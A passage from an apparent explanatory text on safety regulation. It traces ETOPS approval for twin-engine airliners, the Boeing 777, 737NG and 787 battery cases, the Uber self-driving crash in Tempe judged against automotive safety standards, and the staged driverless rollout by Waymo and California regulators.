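An engine needs its own certificate, but for ETOPS the FAA also evaluates it together with the airframe, because the same engine can behave differently on another aircraft. The airframe must have at least three independent electrical generators and cargo fire suppression that lasts for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The FAA then reviews the service record of the airframe and engine together and lists the modifications and maintenance that every aircraft of the type needs before it can fly ETOPS routes.

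Even then, no airline may use the permission until the FAA has approved the airline itself. Inspectors look at its maintenance, crew training and flight planning. They also watch a validation flight, on which the crew deals with emergencies such as the loss of one engine's thrust, unless the FAA has already seen this in a simulator. The FAA can therefore refuse to let an airline with poor maintenance fly a route that a competitor flies in the same aircraft model.

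The FAA can also reduce or withdraw permission. Each month, manufacturers and airlines recalculate the shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. If the world fleet's rate exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers for corrections, and it can order changes or withdraw the type's approval. If one airline's rate is too high, the FAA can shorten that airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its approval.

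The FAA does not revoke an airline's approval for a high shutdown rate alone, because a single shutdown can put a small fleet over the limit. A fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and could have seven shutdowns while staying under the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten accumulates 73,000, so one shutdown raises its rate to 0.014 and keeps it over the limit for a year. The airline must investigate each shutdown. The FAA acts if the corrections do not work or if the shutdowns point to a fault in how the airline runs its ETOPS programme.

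Airlines and the FAA also had to settle what counts as a shutdown. It counts if a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again, even if the engine then runs normally, but not if an engine keeps running without producing the required thrust. The shutdown rate is therefore an incomplete measure of the danger, since an engine stuck near idle may be little help over an ocean.

### Why two good engines can fail together

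Suppose each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, or 0.00002 times an hour. On a ten-hour flight, either engine could stop first:

2 × 10 × 0.00002 = 0.0004, or one flight in 2,500

The other engine must then run for a three-hour diversion. The probability that it stops too is:

3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006

If the failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.0004 × 0.00006 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about 2.4 double failures per 100 million flights. Per flight hour, that is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, well below the 10⁻⁸ the FAA allowed in 1985 for double failures from all independent causes.

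The estimate places every first failure three hours from an airport, which is pessimistic. It also applies the average shutdown rate to the whole flight, although engines stop far more often during take-off and climb than in cruise. But the surviving engine has to work harder, which could expose unnoticed wear.

The risk of losing both engines depends on the product of their shutdown rates, so halving the rate for each engine cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) used this relationship to argue for longer flights. Its risk index multiplies the route length by the average distance to a diversion airport and by the square of the shutdown rate. With half the shutdown rate, a twin-engine plane could fly a route of the same length with four times the average diversion distance at the same calculated risk.

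But the calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, and they may not if the same mechanic works on both. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 comes from a mistake the mechanic made on both engines, and that the second engine then stops during the diversion. The probability of losing both is now at least 0.0004 × 0.001 = 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 40 per 100 million flights, about 17 times the independent figure of 2.4. Better engines would reduce the independent figure but would not prevent the mechanic's mistakes. Programs written by separate teams can also fail together because of shared mistakes, as can several copies of one AI model.

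An Eastern Air Lines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics incorrectly installed the magnetic detectors that catch metal chips in the oil. Fuel is another shared cause of engine failure. An Air Canada 767 landed without engine power in 1983 because it had taken on too little fuel, and an Air Transat A330 did so in 2001 after a fuel leak. The FAA called shared causes of engine failure, and failures that spread from one engine to another, and empty tanks the biggest threat to long flights.

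The FAA mostly deals with these dangers through working rules. For example, no one person should service both engines at the same time, and crews need a warning while they still have enough fuel to divert. The numerical targets of 1985 applied only to independent causes. This seems sensible because operators can count single shutdowns, but double ones are too rare to measure their rate. The 2.4 figure therefore covers only part of the risk, and probably the smaller part.

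### The 777 gets 180 minutes without a service record

Boeing did not want to wait years for permission to fly its new 777 across oceans, so it asked the FAA to grant 180-minute approval at the same time as it approved the aircraft itself. In *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (The Seattle Times, 1993), Boeing promised more than 70 new tests of the engines and more than 140 of other systems.

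The FAA agreed in 1994 to accept five things together in place of service experience: design for reliability, lessons from earlier aircraft, tests, demonstrated reliability, and a system for tracking problems. A 2003 Federal Register notice describes the two main tests. Each type of engine, complete with its casing and fittings, had to run through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. An aircraft with that engine then had to make 1,000 real flights. The FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines on 30 May 1995, about a week before it entered service. Versions with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines followed in October 1996.

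European regulators objected to approval without a service record. The aviation journalist Norris reported in 1995 that they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before allowing the General Electric version to fly under a 180-minute limit. The FAA itself had written that service experience was generally necessary to find problems that certification missed.

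Statistics supported the objection. Only 91 of the 1,000 test flights lasted two hours or more. Even if the flights had averaged two hours, the engines would have run for a combined total of only 4,000 hours. Engines that shut down ten times as often as the 0.02 standard allowed would still have had about a 45% chance of completing the test without a shutdown. The FAA acknowledged that the test could not establish the true shutdown rate with much confidence. It regarded the flights as a last check, reasoning that a well-designed aircraft should have no significant failure in so few flights.

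The 777 did well in service. None of the three engine types had a shutdown in its first year. The 12-month shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric, which exceeded the 0.02 limit for one month. In March 2003 a United Airlines 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew 177 minutes on the other before landing in Hawaii.

There were some close calls despite the good rates. Engineers found significant design problems in all three engine types after approval, and for two years the FAA worried that the new process had failed. In August 1996 a crew shut down an engine because someone had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during a fleet-wide upgrade. Six weeks later the same problem caused another shutdown. If the mistake had affected both engines of one aircraft, the calculation that assumed independent engine failures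 would have been invalid.

The ground tests had already produced evidence of most of the early engine faults. When engineers took the test engines apart, they recorded worn or damaged parts as minor deviations and were not required to assess how the damage might progress. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions. In 2003 the FAA required a complete teardown and analysis. It also changed the purpose of the flight test from demonstrating reliability to showing that the aircraft could handle long flights and diversions.

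Boeing's next attempt, with the 737 Next Generation, went worse. Boeing repeated much of the 777 programme but left out the 1,000-flight test. The FAA agreed to consider 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours of service instead of 250,000. The fleet reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without a shutdown.

Six shutdowns from three causes followed between May and July, and the rate peaked at 0.085, well above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute approval. The FAA had not yet finished its assessment, so it withheld approval until the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and the rate had fallen to 0.020.

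The clean start was weak evidence, because an engine with a true rate of 0.085 has about a 28% chance of running 15,000 hours without a shutdown. The fleet would have needed about 60,000 clean hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.05. The test results had looked as good as the 777's, so the 777's success does not prove that such tests reliably separate good designs from bad ones. It is better evidence that careful design and testing can work when engineers keep looking for faults in service and correct them quickly.

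### The 787 battery and a failed prediction

The 787 was also designed for ETOPS from the start, but it had trouble with its batteries. *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston on 7 January 2013, with no passengers aboard. The fire was in a lithium-ion battery for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. Later that month another 787 had a serious battery failure on a domestic flight in Japan, and regulators grounded the model.

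During certification, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery cell would fail and release smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the second failure occurred, according to AINonline's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013). Two failures in 100,000 hours is 200 times the predicted maximum rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures so soon would have been about one in 20,000.

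The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in fewer than 250,000 hours. It found that Boeing had based its estimate on the failure records of other, similar lithium-ion batteries, and said this method was probably inappropriate.

Boeing had also tested whether a failure in one of the battery's eight cells could spread, and found no sign that it could. In Boston, a short circuit in one cell overheated its neighbours. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing the battery to limit the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for missing the deficiency. A more accurate failure rate for single cells would not have corrected this mistake, because Boeing had misjudged how one cell's failure could affect the others.

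DeSantis argues that regulators should apply ETOPS-like principles to new technology such as these batteries. The 777 programme supports the idea in part. Its engineers tested the whole propulsion system and worked through the faults of earlier aircraft, while the 787's battery estimate rested on what turned out to be a poor comparison. Keeping early flights close to airports would have given crews a better chance to land after a battery fire, though it would not have prevented one. Those flights would also have exposed the error quickly. Confirming a rate of one in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without an event, but fewer than 100,000 hours of flying by the 787 fleet were enough to show that the estimate was badly wrong.

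## The Uber test-car death in Tempe and the automotive safety standards

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its driving system had reported no fault, whereas the 787 battery fire in Boston began with a component failure, a short circuit. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

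Four standards now cover different parts of what went wrong. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers systems that are unsafe even when they work as built, UL 4600 covers the whole safety argument for a driverless vehicle, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning. Only ISO 26262 existed in March 2018. None of the four is aimed at prototypes with a test driver, since the ISO documents apply to series-production cars and UL 4600 applies to vehicles that nobody supervises. They still help sort out the causes of the crash.

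### The last six seconds

In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
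| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

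The software detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, early enough to stop. It predicted an object's movement partly from its recent positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. Herzberg's classification changed repeatedly as she walked towards the car's lane, so the software kept losing the evidence of her movement. It also based its predictions on a typical goal for each class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Uber had not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk as a goal for pedestrians.

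Uber deliberately included the pause at 1.2 seconds, which it called "action suppression", because a false alarm could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. Afterwards, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually.

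The pause accounts for only part of the missing braking. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ cap that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. To prevent the crash reliably, the software needed to recognise the danger earlier.

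### The backups that Uber had removed or weakened

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes had no means of prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which commands would take priority, so that both systems could run together.

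The remaining backup was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about one second before impact. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. They named her failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

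Uber should have expected some inattention. Research in several industries shows that people monitor automation poorly, and that they get worse at it when failures are rare, which makes a human operator an unreliable backup. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and had dismissed nine of them. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

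Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. After introducing a simpler tablet for recording events, Uber gave both jobs to one person and described this as an operational decision that let it run more cars. In staged validation, this reduction in supervision should have had its own gate, requiring evidence that one person could stay attentive while doing both jobs.

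Uber had more than 1,000 people working on automated driving but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled the safety manager's duties but had no experience in safety management. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered this hazard, but the software's design did not account for it.

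Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if no trip had involved a dangerous failure, the formula from the first section would only have supported a claim that the failure rate was below about one in 17,000 trips.

### Rating malfunctions under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first define the system and analyze its hazards. They turn each hazard into a safety goal, such as "prevent unintended braking", and derive technical requirements for the system, hardware and software. They then test the parts and the complete vehicle against those requirements. The standard's lifecycle continues through production, use, repair and scrapping.

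A government study of ordinary hydraulic brakes shows how much work the first phase can involve. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) used 201 driving scenarios to rate the hazards and produced eight safety goals and 198 requirements.

Each hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) depends on its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability:

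| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
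| 4 | Not used | High probability | Not used |

Exposure refers to the driving situation and not to how often the part fails. Engineers look up the three ratings in a table, but for classes 1 and above, simple addition gives the same answer:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

A total of 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management. A rare situation can therefore receive a low ASIL even if it could be fatal. Aviation, by contrast, bases its assurance levels on severity alone.

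Suppose a fault makes a car brake at full force on a busy motorway. A following lorry could hit it and kill the occupants, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common enough for E4. The driver cannot release the brakes, and those behind have little time to react, which gives C3. The total is 10, or ASIL D. Becker and colleagues also gave unintended deceleration a D. If the fault could cause only mild braking, engineers might justify S2 and C2. The total would then be 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, or ASIL B.

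Becker and colleagues rated insufficient braking D as well. Uber's concern about false alarms was therefore reasonable, but its pause reduced the risk of needless braking by increasing the risk of not braking for a person. Engineers have to manage both hazards together, and at Tempe the operator was supposed to brake when the system did not.

#### Hardware targets and decomposition

For a safety goal at ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets three main targets for random hardware failures:

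- Failures that violate the goal should occur less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour).
- At least 99% of the hardware's failure rate must come from faults that cannot violate the goal by themselves, either because of the design or because a safety mechanism handles them.
- At least 90% of the remaining failure rate must come from faults that would not stay hidden until a second fault made them dangerous.

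Suppose the parts of a brake controller have a combined failure rate of one per million hours. If 99% of those failures are harmless or caught in time, the dangerous ones occur once in 100 million hours. That rate is already at the limit before engineers count combinations of faults. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have about four such failures a year.

These targets do not cover software. As in aviation, developers must instead follow stricter methods of design, review and testing as the ASIL rises.

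Engineers can sometimes split an ASIL D requirement between two parts, a method called decomposition. For example, one computer might decide when to brake while a separate monitor blocks unjustified braking. If either can prevent the hazard alone, engineers may develop both to ASIL B. They may also pair C with A, or D with a part that has no ASIL requirement. If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in each permitted pair add up to at least the original level.

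The parts must be sufficiently independent, so two programs that misread the same camera image would be a poor choice. The 10⁻⁸ target still applies to the two parts together, so decomposition does not allow less reliable hardware overall.

#### Objections to the ratings

The ratings depend on judgement. Becker and colleagues could not agree on whether drivers would find unintended acceleration in one high-speed scenario "normally controllable" or "difficult to control". That one-class difference changes the ASIL by a full level. Defenders can reply that engineers must use the worst rating among the scenarios, and that ISO 26262 requires independent review. Both requirements help, but reviewers who share the engineers' optimism about drivers will probably miss the same mistake.

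Another complaint is that a car can meet ISO 26262 and still drive badly. The training company Omnex agrees, noting in its *ISO 26262 2018 Overview for Engineers* (2019) that the standard is not a system safety standard and does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken. The reply is that the standard still does the narrower job it was written for, and that a self-driving car needs working brakes however good or bad its decisions are.

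### Controllability in a car without a driver

The ASIL method gives a hazard a lower rating when a driver can act to prevent harm. SAE International's scale of automation helps to show when designers can no longer count on the driver to do so. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when asked. Levels 4 and 5 need no driver, although level 4 works only within a stated operational design domain. Uber was developing a level 4 system, but during testing it needed an operator as attentive as a level 2 driver.

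Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability at automation levels 4 and 5. They chose the worst class, C3, because such a car may not have a steering wheel. Four of their five lane-centring hazards were rated ASIL B with an attentive driver but ASIL D without one. The fifth, steering too far and leaving the lane, was ASIL D even with an attentive driver.

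They also used D for a level 2 car whose driver had stopped paying attention, because they considered such misuse foreseeable. Studies they cite found that people took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer than usual to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. Other studies suggest that a driver may need about ten seconds to refocus on the road. Uber's design gave its operator one second without an alert and then 0.2 seconds with one.

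Sources differ somewhat on what else can count as control. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* takes controllability to mean control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. But the definition that Brewer and colleagues quote covers everyone involved, including passengers and people outside the car. They also accept that another vehicle system could improve controllability if it is sufficiently independent. Starting from C3 is safer because the developer must then prove that such a system works.

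The change affects the design as well as the rating. When a lane-centring system fails in an ordinary car, it can switch off and leave the steering to the driver. A driverless car has to keep steering after the fault until it can stop safely. Its brakes and steering may need more redundancy than their manufacturers planned, because the original safety analysis assumed an attentive driver.

### Working as built and still unsafe

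In Tempe, the sensors worked and the braking software followed its design, so most of the failure was not a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses such cases. It covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequacies in a system's specification or performance.

| Part of the Tempe failure | Type of problem | Most relevant standard |
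|---|---|---|
| Classification kept changing | Weak performance | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk; lost position history | Inadequate specification or design | ISO 21448 |
| Pause before braking | Unsafe design choice | ISO 21448 |
| Factory braking switched off | Lost backup | UL 4600 |
| Operator watching a phone | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 |
| No safety plan or safety manager | Weak organisation | ISO 26262, UL 4600 |

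The division is slightly blurred because, as ISO acknowledges, one could call an inadequate specification a systematic fault. Still, engineers following ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, while those following ISO 21448 ask whether the intended function is safe.

They look for triggering conditions, the specific conditions in a driving scenario that expose a weakness and start a dangerous reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a car and stops the vehicle on a highway. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, which exposed the unstable classification and the missing prediction.

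The ISO standard also covers driver behaviour. Its example of indirect misuse is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a level 2 car, which does not cause the car's mistake but makes it harder to correct. The standard excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. Uber's operator was breaking an explicit rule, so a company might argue that her conduct was abuse, not misuse. Given the 18 earlier cases, that would be a weak excuse for not planning for it.

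#### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm by testing | Change the design or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | No direct action needed | Search for them and estimate the remaining risk |

Engineers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. They can fix a known hazard by, for example, improving a sensor or banning operation at night. They look for unknown hazards using long road tests, varied simulations and reports from cars in service. Jaywalking should have been in Uber's known hazardous group before the crash, but a hazard known only to the test drivers does not lead to a design change.

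Before release, the developer sets an acceptance criterion (how much risk is reasonable) and validation targets (what evidence will show that the car meets the criterion). If the criterion allows one dangerous false braking event per 100,000 km, the target could be 300,000 km without one, which gives 95% confidence under the assumptions in the first section. Engineers also check that they have dealt with the known hazards and that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. They then recommend for or against release, possibly with conditions. Monitoring continues after the sale, under a clause that ISO added in 2022.

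The Good–Turing estimate offers a partial way to measure scenarios that nobody has thought of. If testers record 20,000 road situations and 100 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is about 100 ÷ 20,000, or 0.5%. This indicates whether testing is still finding new kinds of situations, but not how many of them could be fatal. The estimate also fails if the cars move to a city with different roads.

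ISO 21448 can also be criticised for leaving the acceptable level of risk to the developer. Its defenders usually reply that a parking system and a driverless taxi need different limits, and that traffic statistics can supply a starting point. That is true, but a company under commercial pressure still has some room to choose a limit that it already meets.

### Making the whole argument

UL 4600 brings the separate analyses together in a safety case, which links each claim about the vehicle's safety to evidence. The US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The standard gives long lists of hazards, pitfalls and types of evidence that developers must consider, and many of the items can be left out only with a justification. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or a particular sensor.

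Although UL 4600 does not cover supervised tests, its method would have made Uber's main assumption visible. In a safety case, Uber might have claimed that the operator would take over in time whenever the software could not brake. The supporting evidence would have had to include reaction times and records of where operators looked. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim remains true in use. A good indicator would have been the share of time that operators spent looking away, and a figure of 34% would have refuted the claim without anyone getting hurt.

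An independent assessor must examine the safety case and the evidence behind it. The assessor may work for the same company but must be outside the development team's control. An internal assessor has access to detailed information that outsiders often lack, but can also come under pressure from the employer, as happened at Boeing. An outside assessor faces less of this pressure, but some remains if the developer chooses and pays the assessor.

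Some engineers would prefer a standard with a driving test and a pass mark, because two companies can satisfy UL 4600 with very different vehicles and different ideas of acceptable risk. Supporters answer that developers could tune a car to pass a fixed test, and that no affordable test can cover the rare events that matter most. A short test could still catch obvious incompetence, such as failing to stop for a person pushing a bicycle, so the two approaches work better together. (The section on the 2026 United Nations rules takes up wider criticism of safety cases.)

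### What machine learning adds

In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network learns from examples, and its behaviour depends on millions of numerical values that nobody wrote individually. Tests can run every line of its code without showing whether it recognises a pedestrian with a bicycle. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the earlier standards to address this problem.

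A large addition in the specification covers datasets, which engineers must analyse for safety, specify, design, check and maintain. For a system like Uber's, one requirement might be to have enough images, from several angles, of people pushing bicycles at night and away from crosswalks. Another might be to test on images from streets that do not appear in the training data. Without such requirements, a large dataset could still consist mostly of easy cases.

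ISO/PAS 8800 also covers metrics and their thresholds, and average accuracy can be a poor metric. Suppose a network classifies each image correctly 95% of the time, takes ten images a second, and makes independent errors. It then has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of making at least one error in two seconds. Such errors would do little harm in software that keeps an object's history, but they could be dangerous in software that discards the history whenever the label changes. A better metric for Uber would have been how often the software predicted a pedestrian's path correctly in time for the car to stop.

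In the assurance argument, developers must then explain why the data represent road conditions, why the metrics reflect real danger and why the results justify the safety claim. ISO provides for both numerical targets and qualitative arguments. After release, developers must monitor the system, collect field data and periodically re-examine the argument. The specification also covers retraining, with new validation and approval before the changed model goes back into cars.

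ISO says the document covers machine learning in general and does not go into the details of deep neural networks or other specific methods. It also excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, even though such AI can affect safety. An engineer looking for a required accuracy figure may find this frustrating. The best defence of the approach is that a suitable figure depends on the rest of the car, as the example of the changing labels shows, and that detailed rules for one type of network could soon be obsolete. ISO issued the document as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard, and already lists it for revision.

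### Who could have stopped the test?

US carmakers normally certify their own vehicles as compliant with federal rules, and the regulator may check them after sale. When the NTSB reported in 2019, no federal safety standard covered automated driving or required automatic emergency braking, so Uber did not break one by switching off Volvo's system. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator on board.

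Federal guidance encouraged developers to publish safety self-assessments, but submission was voluntary and the regulator did not evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended requiring the assessments and having the regulator review them. It also wanted Arizona to have experts examine a company's plans for managing crashes and inattentive operators before issuing a test permit.

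Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later under much tighter conditions. It limited the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and 25 mph, with two employees in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It shortened the braking pause in steps and tested the effect before removing the pause. In a company simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation is good evidence that Uber had fixed the known problem, but engineers had written the software after learning exactly what happened in the crash.

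## Driverless taxis from Waymo and Cruise: release in stages

Uber had an employee at the wheel when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. A driverless taxi company must remove that employee, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has done this on the largest scale in the United States. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was its main rival until a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Both companies moved through California's permit stages, and both had problems that their earlier testing had not revealed.

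### Waymo's route to driverless service

Waymo began testing on public roads in 2009 and had driven over 20 million miles by 2020, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). It now operates in 15 US cities. It expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On public roads, an operator usually supervises the cars at first. Employees then ride without an operator, and then members of the public do. Waymo introduced freeway driving in the same way. Employees began taking driverless freeway rides in Phoenix in January 2024, and the public joined them in November 2025.

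Before driverless service starts in an operational design domain, Waymo's engineers test the proposed software in simulated emergencies. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how they draw these scenarios from human crashes, test driving and their own knowledge of the area. They measure how often the simulated car collides and how often someone would be seriously hurt. Its results have to compare well with those of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, a harder standard than the average driver. But these tests cover urgent conflicts that other road users start, so they would probably miss a fault such as driving past a stopped school bus.

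When an operator takes over during supervised driving, nobody sees what the car would have done, so Waymo simulates the rest of the event as if the operator had not intervened. In over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, including 65,000 driverless miles, Waymo counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones. The simulated results depend on assumptions about how the other people would have reacted.

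Waymo combines all these results with engineering judgement to decide whether to move to a new stage. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company repeats the process for new software, vehicles and operating domains, and delays the move if it has not established readiness. Serious safety issues go to a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. In Waymo's safety-case paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò and colleagues (2023) divide the safety argument into hardware, driving behaviour and operations, and expect to revise it as evidence from service comes in.

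Uber's programme in Tempe had no comparable process. However, Waymo's published method gives no crash rate or mileage for completing a stage, whereas the engine shutdown rate that a twin-engine airliner needed for a 180-minute diversion was public. Waymo can reasonably reply that no single number covers every hazard of city driving. But without published thresholds, outsiders have little way to tell whether the company has held itself to a strict standard, particularly since product executives sit on the board.

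### California's permits

California provides an outside check. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means service outside a testing programme. The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the minimum distances:

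| Step | Low-speed vehicles | Most vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From supervised to driverless testing | 10,000 miles | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| From driverless testing to deployment | Another 10,000 | Another 50,000 | Another 500,000 |

To get a permit, a manufacturer must complete the required miles and submit a safety case that covers at least 14 areas, which the DMV may ask outside experts to examine. Before allowing deployment, the DMV must find that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define this term. Critics of the draft complained that the DMV's idea of a safety case was broader than the one in UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the complaint. Companies that run robotaxis must also meet separate requirements from the California Public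 Utilities Commission.

A permit covers only the operation that the manufacturer described. Seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, require a modified permit, which brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the agency can also restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions without stopping it.

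The mileage minimum is weak evidence of safety. By the zero-failure formula, 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once in 500,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as they do would still have about a 37% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. Sidley notes that California will be the only state with such a minimum, despite research suggesting that proving safety would take hundreds of millions of miles. I think the minimum is more useful for ensuring that a company has some road experience before the DMV judges its safety case.

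### How many miles would be enough?

The best-known version of that research is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They started from the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For a fleet that has had no deaths at all, the zero-failure formula gives:

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

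Detecting a modest improvement takes far more driving. If driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence. Over that distance, there would be about 120 deaths with human drivers and about 96 with driverless cars. That difference of 24 must be distinguished from chance variation of about 10 in either direction. Injuries are much more common, so detecting a 20% reduction in them takes only about 161 million miles.

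Waymo has now passed the distance for injuries and almost reached the one for deaths. It reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts crashes of each type, regardless of fault, and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas it serves.

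| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

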